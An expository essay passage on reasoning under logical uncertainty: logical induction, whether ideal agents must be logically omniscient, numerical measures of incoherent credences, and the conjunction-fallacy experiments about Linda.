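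1. Each day, the reasoner announces credences, which serve as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and she must buy or sell shares at her own prices.
2. A slow process lists theorems. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders see the prices so far and place orders. The time a trader takes to work out its strategy on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time.
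4. Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsity that the listed theorems do not yet rule out by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
5. A trader exploits the reasoner if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits her. The power of n in step 3 can be as large as we like, so a trader may use far more time than any real bookmaker has, but it cannot simply look up the digits of pi.

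Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process lists the theorem on day 20, the trader's worst position is on day 19, when it has spent $9.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 20 each share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on every share it has bought or will buy. The trader exploits the reasoner because its possible losses never exceed $9.50 while its gains grow without limit.

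Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Their program combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day and giving each a budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices are guaranteed to exist only if the traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. If the trader instead moves smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does not trade.

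The prices of a logical inductor always converge. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. These limits also satisfy the axioms of probability. If the reasoner kept all ten values of our digit at 20 cents, a trader could wait until the listed theorems implied that exactly one value is correct. The trader could then sell the reasoner one share in each value every day, receiving $2 and owing $1.

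This approach also gives a reason for the mathematician's credence of 0.1. Take a sequence of digits of pi whose positions grow so fast that nobody could compute them in time, and on day n ask whether the nth of them is a 7. Suppose that 7s make up a tenth of these digits and that no efficient method can pick out a group in which they are more or less common. The price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and gain an average of about 5 cents on each. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if an efficient method can find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to exploit them.

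### What logical induction does not promise

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a reasoner could be certain of two incompatible claims about a computation's output until the computation finished, and still end up coherent. A logical inductor cannot keep making such mistakes in every new case, because a trader would learn to profit from them. But it can make them for any finite time, since finitely many mistakes give a trader only a limited profit. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, including 20 cents for every value of our digit, and it would still be a logical inductor.

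Whether a reasoner is a logical inductor therefore does not depend on any finite part of her record. The criterion cannot show that the colleague is incoherent today, although anyone can see that she is by adding up her ten credences. This is a more precise form of Garber's objection to treating coherence as a distant goal.

We also cannot know in general how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a logical inductor working with ordinary arithmetic, no program can calculate, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible. They add that their program wastes computing power and does not choose which questions to work on, and they call their account "ultimately impractical".

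The program is of theoretical interest. It was designed to be computable and to resist exploitation by efficient traders, and ten other properties that people had wanted from reasoning about logic turned out to follow. These include good calibration, meaning roughly that about 80% of the claims priced at 80 cents are true, at least when the frequency of true claims settles down. A reasoner who does a finite amount of computing each day can therefore approach coherence without being logically omniscient at the start.

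Even in the limit, she does not know all the truths of arithmetic. She becomes certain of every theorem, but her price for a sentence that her axioms neither prove nor refute stays strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can become coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim about numbers whose instances are all true.

### Would an ideal agent be certain of every logical truth?

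Some philosophers doubt that even reasoners with unlimited cognitive abilities have to be logically omniscient. Skipper's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* adapts an example from David Christensen. Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes down a correct proof that a sentence L is a logical truth. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning as she worked. Christensen argues that she should become less confident of L, because otherwise she would be assuming, without independent reason, that the drug had not affected her.

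Now suppose that Dr. Smart never makes mistakes in logic and that the drug did nothing. Her evidence still suggests that she made a mistake. Whether a particular mind is reliable is an empirical question, so even a perfect reasoner may be unsure that she is perfect. It seems she too should become less confident of L, in which case she is not logically omniscient.

Declan Smithies, whose view Skipper sets out, replies that everyone has the strongest possible justification for believing every logical truth. A fallible logician who learns about the drug cannot make proper use of this justification, so she should doubt L. An infallible logician can use it properly because she is perfectly sensitive to logical facts, so she should think that her proof is probably flawed but that L is certainly true.

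Skipper finds it odd that a person could have a justification that her own evidence prevents her from using, even in principle. He also objects that the infallible Dr. Smart would have to regard herself as extraordinarily lucky. Suppose the same thing happens with 20 proofs, and that flawed proofs reach true conclusions half the time. If all 20 proofs were flawed, the chance that all 20 conclusions were true would be less than one in a million, yet she is certain that they are all true.

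Smithies could answer that she should infer from her 20 true conclusions that the drug probably did not work. But she would then be relying on her sense of logic to show that it was undamaged. This is circular if her certainty about L draws on the abilities that the drug puts in doubt, and Smithies and his critics disagree about whether it does.

Christensen keeps logical omniscience as an ideal but suggests that ideals can conflict. Dr. Smart ought to obey logic, she ought to follow her evidence, and her beliefs ought to fit her opinion of what she should believe. She cannot do all three, so she falls short whatever she does. Skipper replies that Christensen must then deny one of two plausible principles: that nobody is subject to a logically impossible requirement, or that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. He adds that logical omniscience is clearly the requirement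 she should give up. If so, it is hard to see in what sense she still falls short by giving it up.

Skipper assumes that evidence about our own reasoning can affect what we should believe about logic, which some philosophers deny. If we accept that assumption, he has a good case that perfect reasoning and certainty about logic don't have to go together, although the usual picture of the ideal agent combines them. He tentatively suggests that logic may constrain how people reason without ruling out any particular state of belief as less than ideal.

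The example does not support going that far. If Dr. Smart lowers her credence in L to 0.7, she should raise her credence in its negation to 0.3, and nothing she has learned about the drug is a reason to leave that credence at zero. A drug might make her doubt that she even understands the word "not", but then she could hardly trust herself to work out what taking the drug implied about her beliefs.

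### How much logic to work out

That leaves the question of how much logic we should expect a limited reasoner to know. In *Inquiry under bounds*, a series of posts about his book of the same name, Thorstad holds that rationality requires some logical knowledge but less than omniscience. He uses chess, which he calls "logically trivial but computationally intractable", to explain how much.

The rules of chess and the position on the board determine which moves are best, so a logically omniscient player would know before the first move whether White can force a win. As Simon pointed out, no real player could calculate that far. But a player with a minute left who misses a checkmate in one move has made a mistake she could have avoided by looking for a few seconds. Thorstad judges inquiry by its results, so on his consequentialist theory, what the player ought to work out depends on how much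 is at stake and what else she could do with the time.

The same idea applies to someone who has forgotten the fifth decimal digit of pi, gives each possible value a credence of 0.1, and can win a prize by naming the right one. Guessing gives her a one in ten chance, so working out the digit would raise her expected winnings by nine tenths of the prize. If the calculation takes effort worth $3 to her, she should guess for a $1 prize, because calculating would gain her only $0.90, but she should calculate for a $10 prize. Her credences are the same in both cases and pass Hacking's test, so if she guesses for the $10 prize, her mistake is failing to calculate. Thorstad's approach therefore complements Hacking's, because it covers which logical facts she should look for, while Hacking's covers her credences in the meantime.

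### The ideal as a limit

Hacking's standard and the ideal standard would require the same things of someone who knew every logical truth, and in that sense the ideal is a limiting case of his. A logical inductor is also coherent in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive that coherence from the fact that efficient traders cannot exploit its prices.

Thinking about the limit does not help the mathematician decide what to believe now in either case, just as it would not have helped anyone judge the four-square theorem before Lagrange proved it. Her credences of 0.1 are based on how often she can expect each digit to occur and on her inability to predict this one. We can also fault her colleague without knowing what either woman would believe after unlimited thought.

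We don't need the limit to explain why computing the digit would improve the mathematician's credences, though a defender of the ideal might say we do. Accuracy explains it well enough. If she computed the digit correctly and became certain of it, her Brier score would fall from 0.90 to 0.

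## Measuring how incoherent a set of judgments is

A mathematician who is unsure of a distant digit of pi is incoherent by the usual probability axioms, and so is a colleague whose credences in the digit's ten possible values add up to 2. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) cites psychological studies in which people break the axioms in many settings, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly. If people are classified only as coherent or incoherent, nearly everyone is incoherent, and reducing a large error to a small one doesn't change a person's classification.

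Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* treats incoherence as a matter of degree. Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled* explains the book's guiding idea by contrasting two kinds of goods. The runner-up for a dream job gets nothing, but someone who has partly learned a language already benefits. Staffel thinks coherence is a good of the second kind. To show this, she needs a way to measure how far credences are from coherence and a reason to think that being closer is better.

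Staffel prefers numerical measures of incoherence to a list of which of a person's judgments fit together. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are less incoherent than 0.9 and 0.9, but a list would not show the difference, because in both cases each credence is fine alone and the pair is not.

### Sure loss and the size of the bets

The forecaster who gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain is certain to lose 0.20 if she pays 0.6 for each of two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. If the tickets paid 100 and her prices rose to match, she would lose 20, so the loss alone cannot be her degree of incoherence. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed dividing it by the size of the bets. In one version they divide by the total stakes, where a ticket's stake is the amount it can pay. The two tickets that pay 1 have total stakes of 2, so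 the forecaster's degree of incoherence is 0.20 / 2 = 0.1. The degree is the highest ratio of loss to stakes that the bookmaker can reach with any choice of bets.

Some mistakes don't affect the result on this version. Suppose the forecaster also gives 0.6 to wind and 0.6 to no wind. The bookmaker can now take 0.40 from her, but the stakes total 4, so the result is still 0.1. If she instead gives wind and no wind 0.55 each, including bets on wind would reduce the result to 0.30 / 4 = 0.075, so he leaves them out and gets 0.1 again. In either case, she could correct her credences about wind completely without changing her degree of incoherence.

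Another version limits the stake on each ticket to 1 and takes the largest total loss. The forecaster then scores 0.20 for rain alone, 0.30 if she also has credences of 0.55 in both wind and no wind, and 0.40 if those credences are 0.6 each. Staffel favours this version. Its drawback is that people who answer more questions have more chances to lose, so its scores are a fair comparison only between people who have credences in the same propositions.

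The two versions can rank people differently. In the earlier example of a storm that could hit any of three villages, a forecaster gave 0.5 to each village and 0 to each pair, and lost at least 0.50 on six tickets. Suppose two people answer those six questions and the two about rain, and the two subjects are logically unrelated. One person makes only the rain mistake, and the other makes only the storm mistake. Divided by total stakes, the storm mistake scores 0.50 / 6, or about 0.083, which is less than the rain mistake's 0.1. With each stake limited to 1, the storm mistake scores 0.50, which is more than the rain mistake's 0.20.

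### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

The other family of measures is based on how far a person's credences would have to move to become coherent. The nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5. The straight-line distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141. We could instead add up the changes, which gives 0.2, or take the largest single change, which gives 0.1.

These last two figures match the two measures of sure loss, as they always do for credences of this kind. Suppose that the forecaster's credences differ from some coherent ones by amounts that add up to 0.2. At the coherent prices, no set of bets guarantees a loss. Changing the price of a ticket with a stake of at most 1 costs her at most the change in price, so no set of such bets at her actual prices can guarantee a loss of more than 0.2. If we choose the coherent credences that need the smallest total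 change, linear programming shows that the bookmaker can always reach this limit. By the same reasoning, the loss per unit staked equals the smallest possible value of the largest single change.

We can also use a distance to judge new opinions of someone who is already incoherent. De Finetti's theorem about extending credences applies only to a coherent set, but De Bona and Staffel point out that we can check whether a further credence makes an incoherent set worse. If the forecaster gives "rain or wind" a credence of 0.4, the total change she needs is still 0.2, because she could lower her credence in rain to 0.4 and change nothing else. If she gives it 0.3, the total rises to 0.3. Only the second credence would therefore be a new mistake, and we can identify it before she has corrected the old one.

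| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss per unit staked | Nearest coherent pair | Straight-line distance | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 1.300 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | the same pair | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

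### The same degree on different evidence

Credences of 0.9 and 0.3 are as incoherent as 0.6 and 0.6 on all of these measures. Yet 0.9 is a much better credence in rain than 0.6 if the barometer is falling and the sky is black, and 0.9 is much worse if the sky is clear. The measures don't reflect this difference because they depend only on how the forecaster's credences relate to each other.

Staffel considers how to measure departures from several norms at once. One way, which she calls the bundle strategy, is to measure the distance to the nearest credences that all the norms permit. Suppose the forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 0.8, and a further norm tells her to match her credences to known chances. Then the only permitted credences are 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. Credences of 0.9 and 0.3 are still 0.141 away, but 0.6 and 0.6 are now about 0.447 away. The alternative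 is to measure the departure from each norm separately and combine the results. According to Jackson, Staffel does not commit herself to the bundle strategy but thinks it has significant advantages.

### Staffel's case for getting closer

To show that less incoherence is better, Staffel starts from whatever makes full coherence valuable. She then looks for a measure of distance from coherence on which people get more of that value as they get closer. She measures accuracy for the role credences play in representing the world, and exposure to Dutch books for their role in guiding action.

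The gain in accuracy is easiest to see on a square, where the distance across is the credence in rain and the distance up is the credence in no rain. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from the bottom right corner, which is certainty of rain, to the top left corner, which is certainty of no rain. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the corner that matches the outcome. Her point is (0.6, 0.6), and the nearest point on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). The line between them meets the diagonal at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving to (0.5, 0.5) reduces her squared distance from both corners by the square of the distance moved. That is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, so her score improves from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains.

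Moving only part of the way toward coherence also helps. At 0.55 and 0.55, her score is 0.505 whichever case is true. With more propositions, the coherent credences form a solid with flat faces whose corners are the possible cases. Moving straight toward the nearest point of that solid still brings her credences closer to every corner.

Her exposure to sure loss falls along the same path. Suppose she moves halfway to some coherent credences. Any set of bets at her new prices costs her the average of what it would cost at her old prices and at the coherent ones. No set of bets at the coherent prices guarantees her a loss, so the bookmaker can guarantee himself at most half of what he could before. At 0.55 and 0.55, he can take 0.10 from her instead of 0.20. She therefore becomes both more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books, even if she never reaches the diagonal.

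The direction of the change affects accuracy. If she moves from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.35, she halves her degree of incoherence, but if the day stays dry her Brier score worsens from 0.52 to 0.985. De Bona and Staffel concluded in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that preferring more accurate credences is compatible with preferring less incoherent ones, but not equivalent to it. Thorstad suggests in *Accuracy and Coherence* that the two aims often conflict when we change how people think, because beyond a certain point a more accurate way of thinking tends to produce more incoherent judgments.

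Staffel presents her theory as a way to evaluate people from outside, not as advice on what they should think next. Jackson finds this slightly disappointing because the book is about thinkers who fall short of the ideal, and they might want such advice.

### Konek on guiding action

Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts Staffel's use of accuracy but objects to her use of Dutch books. He borrows the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Joshua has to choose between option F, which is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and option G, which is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the real chances, F has an expected value of 3.8 and G has an expected value of 4.6.

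If Joshua uses his credence in heads, he chooses G. If he uses his credence in tails, he gives heads a probability of 0.8 and chooses F. Since an incoherent person might act on either credence, Konek adds the expected values of the two choices.

| Credences in heads and tails | Choice based on heads | Choice based on tails | Sum of expected values | Sure loss per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
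| 0.2 and 0.2 | G | F | 8.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | F | F | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | G | G | 9.2 | 0 |

If Joshua moves to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, nobody can make a Dutch book against him any more, but he makes a worse choice. Someone with credences of 0.2 and 0.794 is open to a small sure loss but, given the chances, can expect to do at least as well as someone with 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depends on the toss. Konek also observes that a conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may be equally safe from Dutch books, though the forecaster's credences are much better guides to action.

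Staffel suggests moving straight to the nearest coherent credences only when a person has no information that favours another correction. Joshua knows the chances, so she does not tell him to move to 0.5 and 0.5. Konek's objection is that she has picked the wrong measure of practical value. He agrees that a Dutch book is a sure sign that a person's credences guide them worse than other credences would, but denies that the size of the loss measures how much worse.

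He proposes to measure how much a person's credences cost her on average over the decisions she may face. Suppose a shop sells tickets that pay 1 if it rains, and every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain buys whenever the price is below 0.60. If it rains, she misses the profit on tickets priced above 0.60, and her average shortfall is (1 − 0.6)² / 2 = 0.08. If it stays dry, she loses what she paid for the tickets she bought, and her average shortfall is 0.6² / 2 = 0.18. Both figures are half the Brier score for that credence. The Brier score therefore measures how well credences guide action as well as how accurate they are, at least if all prices are equally likely.

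Other assumptions about which decisions she will face lead to other scores. Konek proves that, under fairly weak conditions, these scores are all strictly proper, which means that a person with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score better than any others. This is because she picks the option with the highest expected utility according to her own credences in each decision, so she cannot expect to do better by using someone else's.

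In Joshua's case, this is clearly better than counting sure losses. If all ticket prices are equally likely, the total shortfall on his two credences is 0.34 for 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. For 0.2 and 0.8, the expected total given the chances is 0.16. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would therefore help him on the whole, even though it hurts him in the choice between F and G. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 would help him more, but the two moves score equally well on the measure of sure loss.

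The repair works smoothly if one score measures both accuracy and guidance, but accuracy and guidance may need different scores. Konek therefore assumes that the two scores are "sufficiently similar", which he defines mathematically. The Brier score is similar enough to two other popular scores, the logarithmic and the spherical, but those two are not similar enough to each other. If we use one for accuracy and the other for guidance, no small change to credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation is guaranteed to improve both.

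Konek admits that he has no full defence of this assumption, and it is not obvious why a person's measure of accuracy should resemble one that depends on which decisions she is likely to face. His proof also covers only a single claim and its negation. Unlike Staffel's argument, however, Konek's does not require a convex score, one on which each further step away from the truth adds at least as much to the penalty as the last. It can therefore use the spherical score, which is not convex.

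### Accuracy given up for certain

Neither argument explains why someone with credences of 0.75 and 0.35 is in any way better off than someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. The first pair is less incoherent, but it is not on the straight line from the second pair to the diagonal, and it is much less accurate if the day is dry.

Credences of 0.75 and 0.35 carry a smaller guaranteed loss of accuracy than credences of 0.6 and 0.6. The forecaster with 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.52 whether it rains or stays dry. No pair of credences can beat that by more than 0.02 in both cases, because the average of a pair's two scores is never below 0.50. She therefore loses exactly 0.02 for certain, which is the square of her distance from coherence. For 0.75 and 0.35, the guaranteed loss is 0.005.

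This is an instance of a general theorem. For any continuous, strictly proper score summed over propositions, the degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in score that some other credences would guarantee, provided the measure of distance matches the score. The matching distance is the amount by which a person with the nearest coherent credences expects the incoherent ones to score worse than her own. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 expects a score of 0.50 for herself and 0.52 for the forecaster, so the distance is again 0.02.

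The theorem shows what the degree of incoherence means but not why we should care about it. Someone who thinks only accuracy matters in credences needs a further principle, graded accuracy dominance, which states that a person is in some sense better the less accuracy she is guaranteed to give up. Together, the theorem and the principle imply that a less incoherent person is always better in some sense, whichever direction her credences lie in.

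An analogy with money makes the principle attractive. Suppose one saver chooses an account that is certain to pay £90 less than another she could have chosen, and a second saver forgoes £1 in the same way. The first saver has made the bigger mistake even if her account pays more than the second saver's, in which case we might still prefer to have her money. Similarly, if rain is as likely as not, credences of 0.75 and 0.35 have an expected Brier score of 0.585, which is worse than 0.52. The principle is plausible as a claim about how serious one kind of mistake is, but it doesn't settle whose credences we should want to have.

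### An unlucky toss

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, raises a different problem, about what happens when incoherent people learn something. He argues that if two people respond to the same evidence in the same careful way, luck should not decide which of them ends up more rational. His example has infinitely many possible biases of a coin, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the chance of tails is either 0.9 or 0.1. Ann has credence 0.9 in the first possibility and 0.3 in the second, while Bea has 0.6 and 0.7. Ann is less incoherent, because her credences add up to 1.2 and Bea's add up to 1.3.

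Ann and Bea toss the coin once, and each multiplies her credence in each possible bias by the chance of the result given that bias. If the coin lands tails, Ann's credences add up to 0.84 and Bea's to 0.61, so Ann's total is still closer to 1. If it lands heads, Ann's add up to 0.36 and Bea's to 0.69, so Bea's total is now closer.

The example depends on leaving out the rescaling step of conditionalization. Without it, even someone who started with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would end up with a total of 0.5. Babic leaves it out deliberately, because rescaling would make Ann and Bea coherent whatever credences they started with, so their earlier degrees of incoherence would no longer matter. That reason holds for people whose only mistake is a wrong total, but not for someone who is more confident of "rain and wind" than of rain, because multiplying both credences by the same number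 leaves the mistake in place.

### What the measurement takes from the ideal

To measure the forecaster's distance from coherence, we need to know which pairs of credences are coherent, not which pair an ideal agent would have. On a day with a falling barometer, an ideal agent might have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, which are about 0.58 away from the forecaster's 0.6 and 0.6. If we used that distance as her degree of incoherence, we would also be counting her poor use of the evidence, and we would first have to settle what the evidence supports. Subjective and objective Bayesians disagree about whether evidence always supports a single answer, but they can agree that her distance from coherence is 0.141.

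The measures of sure loss need even less, because a bookmaker can look for the best bets without considering any coherent credences. The search can still be long, since the degree of incoherence is zero exactly when the judgments are coherent, and measuring it is therefore at least as hard as testing for coherence. The bundle strategy needs much more if it includes norms about evidence. To apply it, we have to know which credences those norms permit in the case at hand, which is close to knowing what an ideal agent would think.

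In mathematics, the degree of incoherence, like the test for coherence, depends on which cases we allow. If we allow all ten values of the distant digit of pi, the mathematician's degree of incoherence is zero and her colleague's is 0.1 per unit staked, since she loses 1 on ten tickets. If we allow only the true value, the only coherent credences are 1 for that value and 0 for the rest. The squared distance to coherence is then the Brier score, which is 0.90 for the mathematician and 1.00 for her colleague whatever the digit is. But for someone who gives 0.91 to the value 9 and 0.01 to each of the others, the score is about 0.01 if the digit is 9 and about 1.81 if it is not, so nobody could say how incoherent that person is without working out the digit.

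## Deciding whether a measured incoherence is the reasoner's fault

A degree of incoherence describes a set of numbers, and the person who gave them may not be at fault. She may have made a slip, or answered a different question from the one we meant to ask. Our rule may be wrong for her task, or too hard for her to apply. She may also have used a method that generally works well but failed this time. Psychologists have argued over all of these explanations for the conjunction fallacy, the judgment that "A and B" is more probable than B alone.

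### The Linda experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students to read about Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. But across this problem and a similar one about a dull man called Bill, 88% of people ranked the conjunction higher. Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics did about as badly as students who had taken none.

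Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge Linda's representativeness, meaning how well she matches a stereotype. Another group had ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class. The average ranks for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98.

They then made the relation between the two statements harder and harder to miss.

| Task | People | Favoured the conjunction |
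|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one of the two to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Asking about numbers of people reduced errors much more, at least with another problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of answers. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when people also estimated how many were over 55 before estimating the combination.

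The Linda effect is easy to reproduce. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the problem to 2,058 Americans. On a six-point scale of probability, one group rated "bank teller" 2.43 on average and another rated "feminist bank teller" 3.38, and the results were similar when the same people answered again a few weeks later. The experiment is good evidence of a general tendency, but nobody rated both statements, so we could not use it to show that any particular person was incoherent.

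### Slips and different readings

A slip is the easiest explanation to rule out. If people knew the right answer and occasionally ticked the wrong box, only a minority would err, but 85% did. Tversky and Kahneman also tested practising doctors with lists of symptoms, and on average 91% ranked a combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely symptom alone. When they showed another 24 doctors their own errors of this kind, the doctors did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. They evidently accepted the rule, but an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction has a systematic cause.

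People might instead take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.08 that Linda is a feminist bank teller and 0.02 that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Their credence that Linda is a bank teller is 0.10, so they are coherent, but on this reading they would correctly rank the conjunction as more probable. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the rating scale partly to test this idea, since it isn't odd to rate two statements when one includes the other. They also asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no.

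The word "probability" is a more likely source of confusion. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) point out that "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "credible". If the experimenter wanted a mathematical answer, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, because the conjunction rule holds whatever she is like. People normally assume that what they are told is relevant, so they may look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to solve the problem and then explain what "probability" meant in the question to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 committed the fallacy, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

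Other students read about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in the next. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer left out the number 200, 4 of 25 students made the error, compared with 16 of 24 when they kept the number but asked for a probability. These results count against Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that mentioning a definite number of people helps because it brings to mind one group inside another.

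This is strong evidence that the wording matters, but it does not show that people who favour the conjunction have only misread a word. The bet for $10 did not mention probability, and 56% still chose the option that could not be more likely to win. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes games with poker chips that also have no obvious ambiguity. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of two blue and eight red. She plays against a team of two, who must both draw blue, one from a bag with the same mixture and the other from a bag of eight blue and two red. Her chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but in an earlier study by Fisk and Slattery, 29% of adults said that the team would win. In Marshall and Meins's own experiments, adults who made more errors with chips also made more errors about people like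 Linda.

A later dispute concerned the word "and", which can also combine two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Kahneman and Hertwig tested their rival predictions together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. Asked about 100 people like Linda, one group estimated on average that 9.9 were bank tellers, a second that 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists", and a third that 19.6 were "bank tellers and are feminists". The clearer wording made no difference. A similar story about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, produced no conjunction effect, with estimates of 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republicans who were artists.

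A difference in design may explain why asking for frequencies nearly abolished the error in Munich and Salzburg but not in this replication. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students estimated all three numbers, so they could compare them, whereas each person in the replication estimated only one number for Linda. Counting people probably makes it easier to see that one group includes the other when someone considers both, but it does not stop a stereotype from inflating an estimate made on its own.

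### The wrong norm

Someone who favours the feminist bank teller could also be following a legitimate standard other than probability, such as informativeness, which Tversky and Kahneman considered. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than a forecast of between 3% and 12%, though it is less likely to be right. Similarly, "feminist bank teller" is a more informative guess about what Linda is doing now than "bank teller". But Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people confuse a request for probabilities with a request for informative guesses, and pointed out that this standard does not apply to bets or numerical estimates.

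*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* makes a different suggestion, that the experimenters might know things about Linda that the participants do not. Mentioning feminism could then be a hint. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's ratings fit this, since people gave "bank teller" an average of 3.3 and "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" an average of 3.9, although the two claims are equivalent. But someone who sees the conjunction alongside "bank teller" has received the hint before judging either, so the hint cannot justify rating the conjunction higher.

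Changing the theory of probability does not help either. Tversky and Kahneman list several alternatives to the standard axioms, including the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's "Baconian" theory, and the conjunction rule holds in all of them.

Cohen defended human reasoning more generally in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), where he argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational in their basic ability to reason. He borrowed the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. A tired speaker may garble a sentence, but she still knows the grammar of her language, and linguists work out that grammar from the judgments of speakers like her. Cohen held that the norms of reasoning likewise come only from people's intuitions about particular inferences, organised into a system. Because a theory of people's competence must be built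 from the same intuitions, he concluded that the norms and the competence have to agree. He therefore attributed apparent irrationality in experiments to illusions that arise in special conditions, a lack of education, or experimenters' mistakes about which norm applies or how to apply it.

The argument depends on which intuitions count. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments about Linda. According to one, she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to the other, she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller because she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of them. If these intuitions count, the conjunction rule is not part of the students' competence, and Cohen would have to say that a different norm applies to them. If only considered intuitions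 count, such as those the doctors had after the experimenters confronted them, the rule is still part of their competence. But then people's competence is what they would accept after reflection and discussion, which may have little influence on what they do.

Some evidence suggests that many people are able to apply the conjunction rule. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that a small payment for the right answer reduced errors about Linda, and that errors fell sharply when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three. This supports Cohen's view that the error does not show a permanent inability. It also suggests that people who made the error alone could have avoided it with a little more thought or help, which is a reason to hold them responsible.

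### What abler reasoners do

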